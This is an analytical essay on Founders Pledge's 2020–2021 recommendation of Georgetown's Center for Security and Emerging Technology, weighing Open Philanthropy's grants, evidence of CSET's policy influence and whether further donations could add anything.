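# Founders Pledge's recommendation of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

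## How CSET was founded and funded, 2019

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, DC. Its staff study how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), affect national and international security, and they write mostly for people who make or advise on US policy. CSET opened in January 2019 with $55 million from one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises technology entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended CSET to its members around 2020–2021.

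With an initial $55 million from Open Philanthropy, CSET didn't appear short of money, so whether Founders Pledge's recommendation was good depends on what further donations could still have changed. Judging that requires knowing what Open Philanthropy hoped to achieve with its grant.

### What Founders Pledge does

Founders Pledge says it grew out of Founders Forum, a European network of technology entrepreneurs, in 2015. Members promise to give away part of what they personally make when they sell their company or their shares in it. Many sign years before there is any money, and they owe nothing if the company fails. In *YC and Founders Pledge* (2016), Sam Altman presented the pledge to founders at Y Combinator, the startup accelerator he then ran, as a way to commit first and pick the recipients later. The minimum pledge was once 2% of the proceeds, according to Open Philanthropy's description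 of an early grant. It is now 5%, and the average pledge is above 10%, according to Founders Pledge's *FAQ*.

Founders Pledge charges its members no fee, so other donors cover its costs. One of them, Open Philanthropy, gave it $5.2 million over three years from February 2018 (Open Philanthropy, *Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)*) and another $1.5 million in December 2020 (Open Philanthropy, *Founders Pledge — General Support (2020)*). Open Philanthropy therefore funded both Founders Pledge and CSET, and Founders Pledge disclosed its own grants when it recommended CSET.

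Founders Pledge's recommendations are only advice. Members can give to any non-profit in the world, either directly or through its donor-advised fund, an account in which a donor deposits money or shares now and names the charities later. Between 2015 and the end of 2022, according to Founders Pledge's *2022 Impact Report*, charities and funds received $284 million in grants, of which $66 million, a little under a quarter, went to ones that Founders Pledge recommended. Some of that $66 million would presumably have gone to the same places anyway. The membership has since grown, and in October 2026 Founders Pledge counted more than 2,300 members and $13.6 billion in pledges, with $2 billion already moved to the charitable sector.

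Founders Pledge's research team first picks problems, then solutions, then charities that carry out those solutions. *Our approach to charity* lists six criteria for picking charities: track record, strength of the team, room for more funding, strength of future projects, evidence of cost-effectiveness, and due diligence concerns such as poor transparency. The team usually spends about 20 days researching a charity that it ends up recommending. Policy work is harder to judge than work such as vaccination, because nobody can run a trial on it and several groups have usually pushed for the same change. The researchers gather testimony from the people involved and try to work out what would have happened without the charity. They treat past success mainly as a sign of general competence, since the next political opening may be very different from the last one.

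Room for more funding is the awkward criterion for CSET. An organisation's *funding gap* is the difference between what it could use well over a period and what it already has or expects to receive. A charity that could use $10 million well next year and expects $7 million has a gap of $3 million. The *marginal dollar* is the next dollar given, and its effect may differ greatly from the average effect of the dollars already spent.

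Founders Pledge writes in *How we think about charity evaluation* that the marginal dollar usually does less than earlier ones, because a charity tends to fund its best projects first. The value can also stay about level, as with a charity that hands out malaria nets and can always reach more people, or even rise if new money makes a better project possible. It can also be zero if the charity has no capacity to use more money. Founders Pledge thinks this last case is more common than donors imagine, so it tends not to recommend charities that are unusually good at fundraising. It allows for exceptions, and CSET would have to be one.

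### What CSET set out to do

CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research on new technology for the US intelligence agencies, from 2015 to 2018. He had also worked in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a research institute for growing animal products from cells. He had spent time at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied threats to humanity's long-term survival. According to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, he co-chaired the task force that wrote the government's 2016 strategic plan for AI research and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018.

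Jason Matheny said he founded CSET because he had once needed such a centre himself. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he recalled having to decide, as an official, which technologies the country should develop and which it should defend against, often with less data and analysis than he wanted. He put the centre in Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, partly for its security scholars and partly for its alumni in government. Its offices were close to the Capitol.

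The first of two things CSET planned to produce was policy analysis. Six months in, Helen Toner, its first director of strategy, described this work in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). Most projects would take several months and end in a long report and a shorter version, such as an op-ed, which staff would use as an occasion to brief officials. CSET would also give some agencies quick answers to specific questions. Toner didn't expect most of the value to come from brilliant new ideas, but CSET had time to work out concrete options and officials had little. One early project traced where AI researchers study and where they move afterwards, so that CSET could propose specific changes to US work visas and green cards. CSET also advised the federal standards agency early on to build a national test bed for AI products and write technical standards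 for their safety and reliability.

CSET's second purpose was to train people. Toner saw a shortage of staff who understood machine learning and could also talk to an undersecretary of defense in terms the official would use. CSET would hire early-career researchers and let them run projects, in the hope that they would go on to government jobs. Founders Pledge's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* treats this training as half of CSET's mission. Its results take longer to appear than those of the other half, so it is hard to judge after a year or two.

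CSET chose to focus on AI for its first two years because, in Matheny's view, demand for analysis had grown much faster than supply. Toner and her colleagues had also considered biotechnology but decided against it because the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University already did excellent work there. Quantum computing was a possible later subject, and they kept open the option of dropping AI if it stopped mattering.

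The founding team was very senior for a new organisation. Dewey Murdick, who ran data science, had been chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas had been the CIA's lead open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology. Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, and Michael Sulmeyer had directed plans and operations for cyber policy at the Pentagon. Toner had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Murdick's group collected public data on research papers, investment, job postings and CVs, on the theory that intelligence agencies neglect such material because anyone can get it.

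### The argument for $55 million

Open Philanthropy made the grant in January 2019, and Muehlhauser (2019) announced it on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. Open Philanthropy explains its reasoning on the grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, which CSET's staff reviewed before publication.

The argument was that if AI research kept moving quickly, demands for government action would become more frequent. A big funding decision or a new regulation could then do a lot of good or a lot of harm, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. So it would matter whether officials had good information and advice.

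Open Philanthropy agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, that people in national security and foreign policy often focus too heavily on technological superiority. A country with the best technology can still be unsafe, because superiority does nothing to reduce accidents or to address what Danzig called emergent effects, which are properties of a whole system that no single part has. He cited the First World War as an example. Toner told Wiblin and Harris a version of that story in which one army boards its trains, the others have to board theirs, and the mobilisation becomes very hard to stop, though she wasn't certain the history was right. The emergent effects Open Philanthropy had in mind for AI were arms races, and first strikes by a country that fears losing its weapons if it waits. It thought a single-minded race for superiority could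 make such dangers much worse, and that officials who took accidents and emergent effects seriously could reduce them.

The evidence is weakest for the last step, that CSET's team could persuade officials of this view. Open Philanthropy relied on the team's careers, on Matheny's unusual mix of government experience and concern about risk, and on conversations with leaders in defence, intelligence and policy. It treated those conversations as confidential reference checks, so outsiders can't examine them. This is decent evidence that officials would listen to Matheny, but weaker evidence that they would change their minds about superiority.

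Open Philanthropy wanted CSET to correct a preoccupation with competition with China, but CSET's early agenda could also have reinforced it. CSET took many of its topics from what policymakers were asking about, which in 2019 meant that competition, and the first of the three research streams Matheny described was scientific and industrial competitiveness. But the third stream included how rival countries might avoid accidents and miscalculation. Toner's testimony to a congressional commission on China was also close to what Open Philanthropy was paying for. Her main point was that AI is a broad set of methods, mostly developed in the open, and that treating it like a rocket to keep inside US borders would lead to bad policy.

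### Four reservations and a bet

Open Philanthropy published four doubts alongside its case for funding CSET. The benefits and risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood, so it might be too early to give useful advice. CSET might also do harm by drawing attention to AI and security and so bringing on regulation too soon. Open Philanthropy believed that CSET shared its caution about this, but a badly timed message can do more damage if more officials listen to CSET. Much of the case also depended on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left, which he did about two years later. Finally, any new organisation runs into problems, many of them unforeseen.

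Even so, it called the grant "an excellent bet" within its "hits-based" framework. Hits-based giving means funding projects that will probably fail but whose rare successes could be large enough to justify the whole set. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) was open to work with a more than 90% chance of failure if its expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by probability, was high enough. The essay compares a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths with another that has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Open Philanthropy would regard the two as equally promising, since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500.

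Venture capitalists reason similarly about startups, and the essay also gave historical examples. The philanthropist Katharine McCormick funded the crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, and the Rockefeller Foundation funded the crop research that led to the Green Revolution, a large rise in harvests in poor countries. The essay conceded that lists like this leave out the failures. But if the reasoning holds, a funder shouldn't insist on strong evidence before giving, especially for policy work, which is hard to test. It should ask how much good the best plausible outcome would do and how much damage the worst would do, and it should rely on people who know the field deeply. It also shouldn't go to great lengths to avoid conflicts of interest, because the best-informed people are often friends or former colleagues. Toner's move from Open Philanthropy to CSET is one such tie, and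 the grant page discloses it.

The approach makes the decision hard to check afterwards. Open Philanthropy published no probability of success for CSET and no estimate of what success would be worth, so readers can't repeat the example's calculation for the real grant. A failure would also be weak evidence against the decision if most bets are expected to fail.

Wiblin and Harris described the grant as Open Philanthropy's largest to date. On its grant page, Open Philanthropy explained the size partly by the long commitment that a new centre needs to get started. Presumably people like Hannas and Murdick are easier to recruit with five years of funding than with one. Open Philanthropy added that, even with this grant, it was giving less each year to work on AI risks than to global health or to scientific research.

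$55 million over five years averages $11 million a year. Calculating a funding gap would also require an estimate of how much CSET could have used well, which the grant page does not give. CSET soon found a second funder. In November 2019 the Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian grantmaker, awarded $2 million over 24 months for CyberAI, a CSET programme on AI and cybersecurity, according to Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*.

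Hewlett's money went to one programme, whereas Open Philanthropy topped up CSET's funding in 2021 with *general support*, which the recipient may spend on any of its work. Recipients like general support because they can move it to wherever they need it most. A later, smaller donor will find it harder to see what such a gift adds, because it goes into the same budget as the $55 million. A gift for a named programme is easier to track, although CSET might have paid for that programme anyway.

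## What Founders Pledge recommended and on what evidence, 2020–2021

In 2020, Founders Pledge added CSET to the list of recommended charities in John Halstead's *Safeguarding the future* (2019), a report on how donors could help prevent global catastrophes. Founders Pledge published the report in January 2019 and updated it in December 2020. According to its *2020 research review*, CSET was one of three additions that year, which brought the list to five. The others were the biosecurity work of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a global security non-profit, and research on forecasting led by Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania. The list already included the Center for Health Security and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley. Founders Pledge had recommended CHAI since at least June 2019, when CHAI (2019) announced the recommendation.

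The page recommending CSET has no date. Aidan Goth, the researcher who wrote it, mentioned documents from early 2020 and still treated Matheny as CSET's leader, so it probably dates from 2020 or very early 2021.

Founders Pledge's *Existential risk summary* gives the wider report's argument, which starts from how long the future could be. Humans have existed for 200,000 years and civilisation could last for millions more, so most of what a donor values is still to come, provided nothing ends civilisation first. Founders Pledge thought the chance of a global catastrophe this century was plausibly above 1 in 100, with biotechnology and AI as the greatest threats. It expected governments to neglect such risks, partly because future people can't vote and partly because no single country gets all the benefit of prevention. Its main worry about AI was that people would build systems more intelligent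 than themselves without knowing how to align them with human interests. It also worried that advanced AI could make one state unassailably powerful. CSET was the only one of the five that focused mainly on AI policy.

Goth's page on CSET starts more modestly, with AI's recent progress in image recognition, games, translation and predicting how proteins fold. To show how quickly computer-generated images had become realistic, he borrowed a figure from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by Miles Brundage and colleagues on how people could misuse AI. This is good evidence that AI was improving fast, but the page doesn't explain how fast progress could lead to catastrophe. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI* does so at the top, where it says that humans may give up their place as the most intelligent force on the planet without a clear plan. A donor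 who read only the page on CSET wouldn't learn which catastrophe CSET might help to prevent.

### The three reasons

Founders Pledge gave three reasons for recommending CSET: Open Philanthropy considered it one of the highest-impact organisations in the world working on risks from emerging technology; there was some evidence that it had already influenced US policy for the better; and Matheny had a strong record of founding, scaling and leading influential organisations. Further down the page, Goth wrote that the main reason was CSET's organisational strength, especially Matheny's abilities.

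So the recommendation was mostly a forecast about people, which seems reasonable because the organisation was at most two years old and had few results to assess.

Goth supported the point about Matheny by citing Matheny's time at IARPA, the Future of Humanity Institute and New Harvest. New Harvest is evidence that Matheny could start an organisation, and IARPA is evidence that he could run one and that senior officials trusted him, which is what CSET most needed. But Goth listed these posts without giving results, such as what New Harvest had achieved or which IARPA programmes had gone well under Matheny, so readers largely have to take Goth's word for the "strong track record".

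A reason based on one person also holds only while that person stays. Goth didn't repeat Open Philanthropy's warning about this, and Matheny left soon after the December 2020 update.

Goth acknowledged that new organisations run into unexpected trouble and are riskier to fund than established ones. Matheny's past successes, the partnership with Georgetown, and Open Philanthropy's recommendation reassured him. Matheny's successes and Open Philanthropy's recommendation were already reasons for Founders Pledge's recommendation, so they can't also count as separate protection against its risks. Only the Georgetown partnership adds something, since a large university can supply administration and a reputation that a start-up lacks.

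He also mentioned that several CSET staff had already moved to jobs in the US government, without giving names or a number. This is encouraging for the training half of CSET's mission. But many people who take a job at a security think tank near the Capitol are presumably heading for government anyway. To credit CSET, we would need to know whether its staff got there sooner, reached better jobs, or arrived knowing more about AI than they otherwise would have.

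### The Pentagon's AI principles

CSET gave Founders Pledge two case studies of its influence on policy and let it publish one. The private one could be the stronger of the two, since officials often don't want to publicize who advised them, but donors reading the page could give it very little weight because they couldn't see it.

The public case concerned the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI. In July 2018 the department asked the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory committee chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to draft them. The board presented its proposal at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019, according to CSET. The department adopted the principles on 24 February 2020, and Fortune reported it that day in *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020).

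There are five of them in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*:

1. *Responsible*: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
2. *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
3. *Traceable*: the relevant staff understand how the technology works, with methods and data sources that others can audit.
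4. *Reliable*: each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
5. *Governable*: the department can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Goth picked out the first and fourth principles as most relevant to CSET's work. The fifth seems at least as relevant to catastrophic risk, and the department weakened it. The version in the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* covered systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior", but the department dropped "escalatory", the word closest to Open Philanthropy's worry about arms races and first strikes. The department also replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness" in the fourth principle and removed people's responsibility for "outcomes" from the first. None of these edits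 is drastic, but anyone who influenced the board's draft influenced a text that the department later changed.

Goth wrote that CSET researchers took part in workshops that the department hosted during the drafting, and that the supporting document lists two members of CSET as consultants. Calling them consultants is generous. Matheny and Michael Page, a CSET research fellow, appear in a list of 33 people who gave their input in interviews. A separate list, in an appendix to the supporting document for the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, names 38 people who took part in formal sessions at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. None of them worked at CSET, which had barely opened when the sessions took place, between January and April 2019. This doesn't disprove the claim about workshops, because several participants in the sessions asked the board to withhold their names, and the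 board also ran exercises with defence officials.

The document confirms that the board interviewed two people from CSET. It also interviewed Miles Brundage and others from Google, OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute. The formal sessions included the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. These people presumably wanted different things from the principles, so some of them can't have got everything they wanted. The board said it considered the views of more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments. Heather Roff, an outside expert attached to the project, then wrote the text with members of a board subcommittee. The board added that the people it named did not necessarily endorse the result.

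The interview is only weak evidence that CSET was influential. Suppose the board would have interviewed the head of a well-connected AI think tank 80% of the time if it was going to be influential, and 60% of the time if it wasn't. These numbers are invented, but the gap between them can't be very large when the board was talking to so many people. A donor who started at even odds that CSET was influential should move to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. The board may also have wanted to hear from Matheny because he had run IARPA, in which case the interview had more to do with his earlier career than with CSET's work.

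Some policy research has better evidence of influence. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* opens with the example of a 1991 report on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons, funded by two foundations. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the report, presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed behind with their staff to draft the law that became the Nunn–Lugar programme. By 2013 the programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. Nunn later said that the report had an "astounding effect" on senators. The only evidence that CSET influenced the Pentagon's principles is the interview and Goth's statement about the workshops.

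Founders Pledge openly acknowledged most of this. Goth wrote that he had found no in-depth analysis of the principles' value or of CSET's part in them, and that their effect on the development of safe AI remained to be seen. He took the listing as some evidence of CSET's strong reputation and of its ability to influence people in the security community. The inference about reputation is fair, because a board with many experts to choose from chose to hear from two people at a think tank less than a year old.

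Experts at two large Washington think tanks were similarly unsure what the principles would do. CSIS's *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation* called the proposal good overall but expected trouble in carrying it out. CNAS's *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019) called it a milestone whose effect would depend on strong leadership, support from senior officers and more technical expertise. It is also unclear whether the principles' net effect would be good, because they could make each AI system safer but also make officers more comfortable with AI, putting many more systems into use. In the announcement that the department had adopted the principles, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said the US must speed up its adoption of AI to win future wars.

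### How much Open Philanthropy's endorsement adds

Open Philanthropy had paid for most of CSET and a good part of Founders Pledge. Its first grant to Founders Pledge, in 2016, was $1,032,947 by Open Philanthropy's own figure. It gave another $5.2 million in 2018 and $1.5 million in December 2020, the same month as the update that put CSET on the list. The three grants total about $7.76 million. Grants of $1 million in 2021 and $2.25 million in 2023 followed.

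Nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy's funding of Founders Pledge depended on the recommendation. The money was general support, and Open Philanthropy described the December 2020 grant as a way to strengthen effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Founders Pledge disclosed that Open Philanthropy had made it "several unrelated grants" and mentioned that CSET had started with an Open Philanthropy grant. A careful reader could work out that the endorser had funded both organizations, but Founders Pledge didn't give the amounts.

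The conflict of interest seems to me less of a problem than... the overlap in the evidence.

 

Open Philanthropy had decided in January 2019 that CSET was worth $55 million, so it was bound to think highly of CSET when Founders Pledge asked. That decision had rested largely on Matheny, who was also Founders Pledge's main reason. The case studies came from CSET. A donor who already knew who had founded CSET, who led it and why would therefore have learned little from the endorsement. Open Philanthropy's opinion after watching CSET work for a year or two would have been more informative, but Goth didn't specify whether the endorsement reflected one.

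Founders Pledge still had good reasons to rely on Open Philanthropy, which had staff who specialised in these risks and had spoken to officials whom a small adviser would struggle to reach. Redoing that work badly in Founders Pledge's usual 20 days would not have helped. Founders Pledge used almost the same wording about Open Philanthropy's expertise when it recommended NTI's biosecurity work, so it relied on Open Philanthropy across the whole field rather than as a favour to CSET.

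The defence is strongest on whether CSET was any good. It is weaker on what a further gift would achieve, which Goth admitted to being unsure about. Another drawback is that if Open Philanthropy misjudged the field, the same mistake would affect several of Founders Pledge's recommendations at once.

### Competition with China and catastrophic risk

Goth made his case without discussing any of CSET's papers, although several were already public. *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Andrew Imbrie and colleagues, compared the strengths of the US and China in AI development. Tim Hwang's *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition* (2020) proposed ways for the US to cancel out the natural advantages an authoritarian state might have in AI. In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), Imbrie and Elsa Kania looked for practical ways to work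 with rivals on AI safety.

The last of these easily fits the aim of reducing catastrophic risk, while the other two fit it only on further assumptions. Helping the US stay ahead could make the world safer if the most dangerous systems would otherwise come first from states with low safety standards. But the same advice could make things worse if a US lead makes both countries hurry.

Open Philanthropy called this problem "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm, and its post on AI governance gives an example. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20. If the chance of harm is 40%, its expected value is zero. A funder that accepts frequent failure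 can therefore tolerate far fewer grants that do harm than grants that have no effect.

Open Philanthropy still counted CSET among its grants for reducing risks from *transformative AI*, by which it meant software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It put CSET in the category of better-informed training and advice for governments, especially on issues such as technological competition between great powers. On this view, CSET could succeed without helping the US win, by giving officials who were going to compete with China anyway a better understanding of the dangers.

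That argument is plausible, and it would justify papers on competition if they brought in readers who then took the advice on safety. But neither Open Philanthropy nor Founders Pledge published evidence about what officials took from those papers. On the recommendation page, Helen Toner told donors that the US should put democratic values at the centre of its approach to AI, because they hold alliances together and attract talented people. This too would appeal to someone who mainly wanted the US to win. Founders Pledge never explained why such work would make a catastrophe less likely, so its members were relying on Open Philanthropy for that judgment as well.

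## Whether CSET needed more money, 2020–2021

Founders Pledge told its members only in passing that CSET had a funding gap. Near the end of the recommendation, under open questions, it wrote that it didn't know how much of the gap other money would fill over the next year, and that this could affect what its members' gifts achieved. The recommendation doesn't give the size of the gap or mention what CSET would do with more money.

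Founders Pledge was more specific about another young organisation, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university programme founded in 2020 that it recommended in 2021. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* describes what SERI would do with more funding. SERI wanted about $100,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher, who would also teach one or two undergraduate courses, and $100,000 a year towards the salary of its co-director Paul Edwards, who had no tenured post. Such plans are easier to list for a tiny programme than for a think tank with dozens of staff. But Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's advice in both cases, and only the SERI page tells donors what extra donations would fund.

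### Reserves and staff

In December 2020, the month Founders Pledge updated its wider report, an independent reviewer of AI safety charities came to the opposite view of CSET's needs. In a comparison published every year, the reviewer divided each organisation's cash and pledged grants by its budget for the coming year to estimate how many years it could operate without new donations. CHAI, the Berkeley centre that Founders Pledge also recommended, had $3,892,000 and planned to spend about $2,200,000 in 2021, enough for about 1.8 years. The reviewer was sceptical of charities that asked for donations to hold much more than 18 months' spending in reserve.

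The reviewer didn't do this sum for CSET. The reviewer assumed from the $55 million and the Hewlett Foundation's later grant that CSET needed no more donations for the time being. That is a sensible guess, but the review gives no figures for CSET's spending, budget or reserves. The reviewer also thought that pushing governments for AI policy before the experts agreed was more likely to hinder than to help, and so presumably had little reason to look harder at a policy think tank.

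CSET's founding grant averaged $11 million a year. The Washington Post's *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology* (2019) reported that CSET would start with about 15 staff and planned to expand to 35. (The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported about 20, but counted only researchers.) As a very rough estimate, the grant would provide about $314,000 a year per person with 35 staff, which has to cover offices, data and overheads as well as salaries.

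CSET then grew larger than planned. Wiblin and Harris already called it a 30-person group in July 2019, and CSET reported more than 50 full-time staff in August 2021. At $314,000 each, 50 people would cost $15.7 million a year, which is $4.7 million more than the founding grant provided per year on average.

If CSET averaged 25 staff in 2019, 40 in 2020 and 50 from then on, it would have spent about $20.4 million by the end of 2020. These averages are guesses, and the assumed cost per person could easily be wrong too, since junior researchers cost less than former intelligence officials. Counting Hewlett's $2 million, CSET would have had $36.6 million left, enough to last 2.3 years with 50 staff, until spring 2023. It would have needed another $10.6 million to reach the end of that year, when the founding grant's five years ended.

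If that is even roughly right, Founders Pledge and the reviewer could both have been correct, because CSET would have had plenty of money for 2021 but not enough for 2023.

A shortage in 2023 would matter more to a donor in 2020 if CSET had to commit its money years ahead. The Global Priorities Institute, a research group at Oxford University, told the same reviewer that its years of reserves meant little because it needed several years of funding in place for every employee. If Georgetown had a similar rule, CSET would have needed some of its 2023 money before it could hire anyone on a three-year contract in 2021. A gift in 2020 could then have helped quite soon, despite CSET's large balance.

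### Open Philanthropy's two grants in 2021

Open Philanthropy's list of its AI governance grants up to 2020 includes only one to CSET, the founding grant. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years in August 2021. Both grants were general support to "augment" the founding grant, particularly for work on AI and security. Together they came to $46.92 million, 85% of what CSET had started with.

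CSET gave a different figure when it announced the second grant, saying that Open Philanthropy had just completed agreements with university officials to increase its grant by $42 million, which brought CSET's total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. The $42 million is $3.08 million more than the August grant and $4.92 million less than the two 2021 grants combined. The agreements with Georgetown may have divided the money differently from Open Philanthropy's records, but neither organisation explained the difference. It makes little difference to the total, since Open Philanthropy's three grants add up to $101.92 million. That is about $14.6 million a year if the grants had to last seven calendar years, so the new money fits a centre that had grown about 50% larger than planned.

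By August, Open Philanthropy had much more evidence about CSET than in 2019. In a press release, CSET said that it had produced more than 120 reports, that former staff were working at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress, and that the White House and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had cited its research. It also listed a citation by the National Security Commission on AI, which is less impressive because Matheny was one of the commissioners. Open Philanthropy could check these claims, and it made the larger grant even though Matheny was no longer the director.

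The two grants are good evidence that CSET had a funding gap over several years. Its main funder watched it for two and a half years and then decided that CSET could use another $46.92 million well. So the reviewer's assumption looks wrong for any period much longer than a year.

But we can't tell from the grants whether a gift from a Founders Pledge member in, say, late 2020 achieved anything extra. If Open Philanthropy was going to fill the gap whatever anyone else did, an earlier gift might only have saved it some money. The $46.92 million suggests that the gap was real, but also that outside donors didn't need to fill it. Founders Pledge had said it was unsure how much of the gap would be filled over the next year. A great deal of it was, though a donor at the time couldn't have known that.

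### When one gift displaces another

*Displacement* happens when one donor's gift leads another funder to give less than it otherwise would have. The gift can still be valuable, because the other funder can spend the money it kept on something else.

Take an invented example. A member gives CSET $100,000, and an extra $100,000 of spending at CSET would do 100 units of good. There is a probability *p* that Open Philanthropy gives CSET $100,000 less as a result. In that case it puts the money into its next-best use, which does *v* units of good. The expected value of the member's gift is then:

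(1 − *p*) × 100 + *p* × *v*

| Chance that Open Philanthropy gives $100,000 less | *v* = 20 | *v* = 60 | *v* = 100 | *v* = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92 | 96 | 100 | 102 |
| 50% | 60 | 80 | 100 | 110 |
| 90% | 28 | 64 | 100 | 118 |

Displacement lowers the value of the gift only if Open Philanthropy would spend the money it no longer gives CSET on something worse. If it would spend that money on something equally good, the likelihood of displacement doesn't matter, and if on something better, displacement raises the gift's value.

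The donor also has to compare CSET with other charities. Suppose a small group that no large funder supports could do 75 units of good with the $100,000. When *v* is 60, CSET is the better choice only if *p* is below 62.5%. A donor who thinks *p* is higher has reason to give to the small group, even if they agree that CSET does more good per dollar.

Open Philanthropy tried to fund only work above some threshold of benefit per dollar. If it judged its grants well, the last dollar it gave to CSET should have done about as much good as the last dollar it gave to anything else, which would put *v* close to 100. By Open Philanthropy's own standards, little good would then be lost through displacement. But the member's money would in effect have gone into Open Philanthropy's general budget, which also pays for work on global health and farm animal welfare. A member who chose CSET because they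 worried about catastrophic risks might put *v* much lower than 100.

The money also might not have gone to other work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy wrote that its yearly spending on AI governance varied a lot, depending on staff time and especially on which opportunities it found. That suggests it was shorter of good projects than of money. An extra $100,000 might have sat unspent for years. It would still have had some value, but for a donor focused on AI, that possibility lowers *v*.

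The evidence about *p* is thinner. The January grant was exactly $8,000,000, and a funder that gives such round amounts probably doesn't adjust them for a gift of $100,000. The August grant was $38,920,000, which looks more like a figure calculated from a budget. If so, the funder may well have subtracted CSET's other expected income first, and a gift that CSET had already received would have reduced the grant. But the roundness of the figures is weak evidence, and the size of the gift probably matters more. A gift of $100,000 is about a quarter of one percent of the August grant and easy to ignore, while $5 million from a group of members would have been 13% of it and much harder to ignore.

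Founders Pledge could probably have asked Open Philanthropy's staff whether gifts from its members would change what Open Philanthropy gave CSET, since it called Open Philanthropy its research partner and relied on those staff's knowledge of CSET. If it did ask, the answer isn't in the recommendation.

Outside gifts can also draw in money from a large funder. According to the reviewer, Open Philanthropy sometimes limited its support to 50% or 60% of what a charity needed and left the rest to other donors. Under a strict 60% limit, each $100,000 from other donors would allow another $150,000 from Open Philanthropy. The reviewer objected that this policy forces charities to spend effort on fundraising and may leave good projects without money. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy applied such a limit to CSET. It gave 98% of the $103.92 million total from its three grants and Hewlett's one.

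### What outside donors could still add

Giving to an organisation that already has a rich funder could also make it less dependent on that funder, provide money it can spend freely, and help it grow faster. Founders Pledge made none of these arguments in its recommendation of CSET, so they are worth testing separately.

CSET got 98% of its grants from Open Philanthropy, which had said from the start that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. CSET could not easily have survived losing that support. A second sizeable funder would also have made it easier for CSET to disagree with Open Philanthropy. But small gifts would have done very little to reduce the dependence. Other donors would have had to give about $9.3 million more to bring Open Philanthropy's share down to 90%, roughly a seventh of the $66 million that all of Founders Pledge's recommended charities and funds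 received between 2015 and 2022. A single very wealthy member, or a large group of them, might have given that much.

The need for flexible money is a weaker reason to give in CSET's case. Dewey Murdick, who had become director by August 2021, praised CSET's existing funding for letting researchers work on the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables." Think tanks that rely on project grants may badly need general support, but CSET had received it from Open Philanthropy since 2019.

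The case for faster growth starts from Matheny's view that officials' demand for AI analysis had outrun the supply. If that was true, each extra researcher might have been as useful as the last, and further donations would have been as valuable as earlier ones. But this holds only if a lack of money was limiting CSET's growth. In 2019 Matheny told Georgetown University that CSET had many open positions for students and was eager to fill them, which suggests that, with $55 million in funding, it needed applicants more than donations. This may have changed by late 2020, when CSET had a much larger staff and less of the grant left, and the rough sum above suggests that it was starting to.

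Hewlett's two-year grant is the clearest case of an outside funder funding specific work. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program* describes a new team working on AI, cybersecurity and geopolitics. The team was to write an introduction to the field, study how AI could help attackers and defenders, and introduce the idea of accident risk in cyber operations. The last task is close to the work Open Philanthropy had hoped CSET would do.

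Even with Hewlett's grant, it is hard to say what the money changed. Months earlier, Matheny had told The Hoya that CSET would "focus mainly on AI and cybersecurity for the beginning", and the founding team already included cyber policy specialists. CSET would surely have done some of this work without Hewlett. My guess is that the $1 million a year, which added about 9% to Open Philanthropy's average annual funding, allowed CSET to start the programme earlier and make it larger.

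A member with $100,000 couldn't have done the same. At $314,000 per person a year, the gift would have paid for one staff member for just under four months. It could have done more if CSET had wanted a particular project or post that its existing grants couldn't cover, and the member could have asked CSET for one before giving.

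## CSET and Founders Pledge's AI giving after 2021

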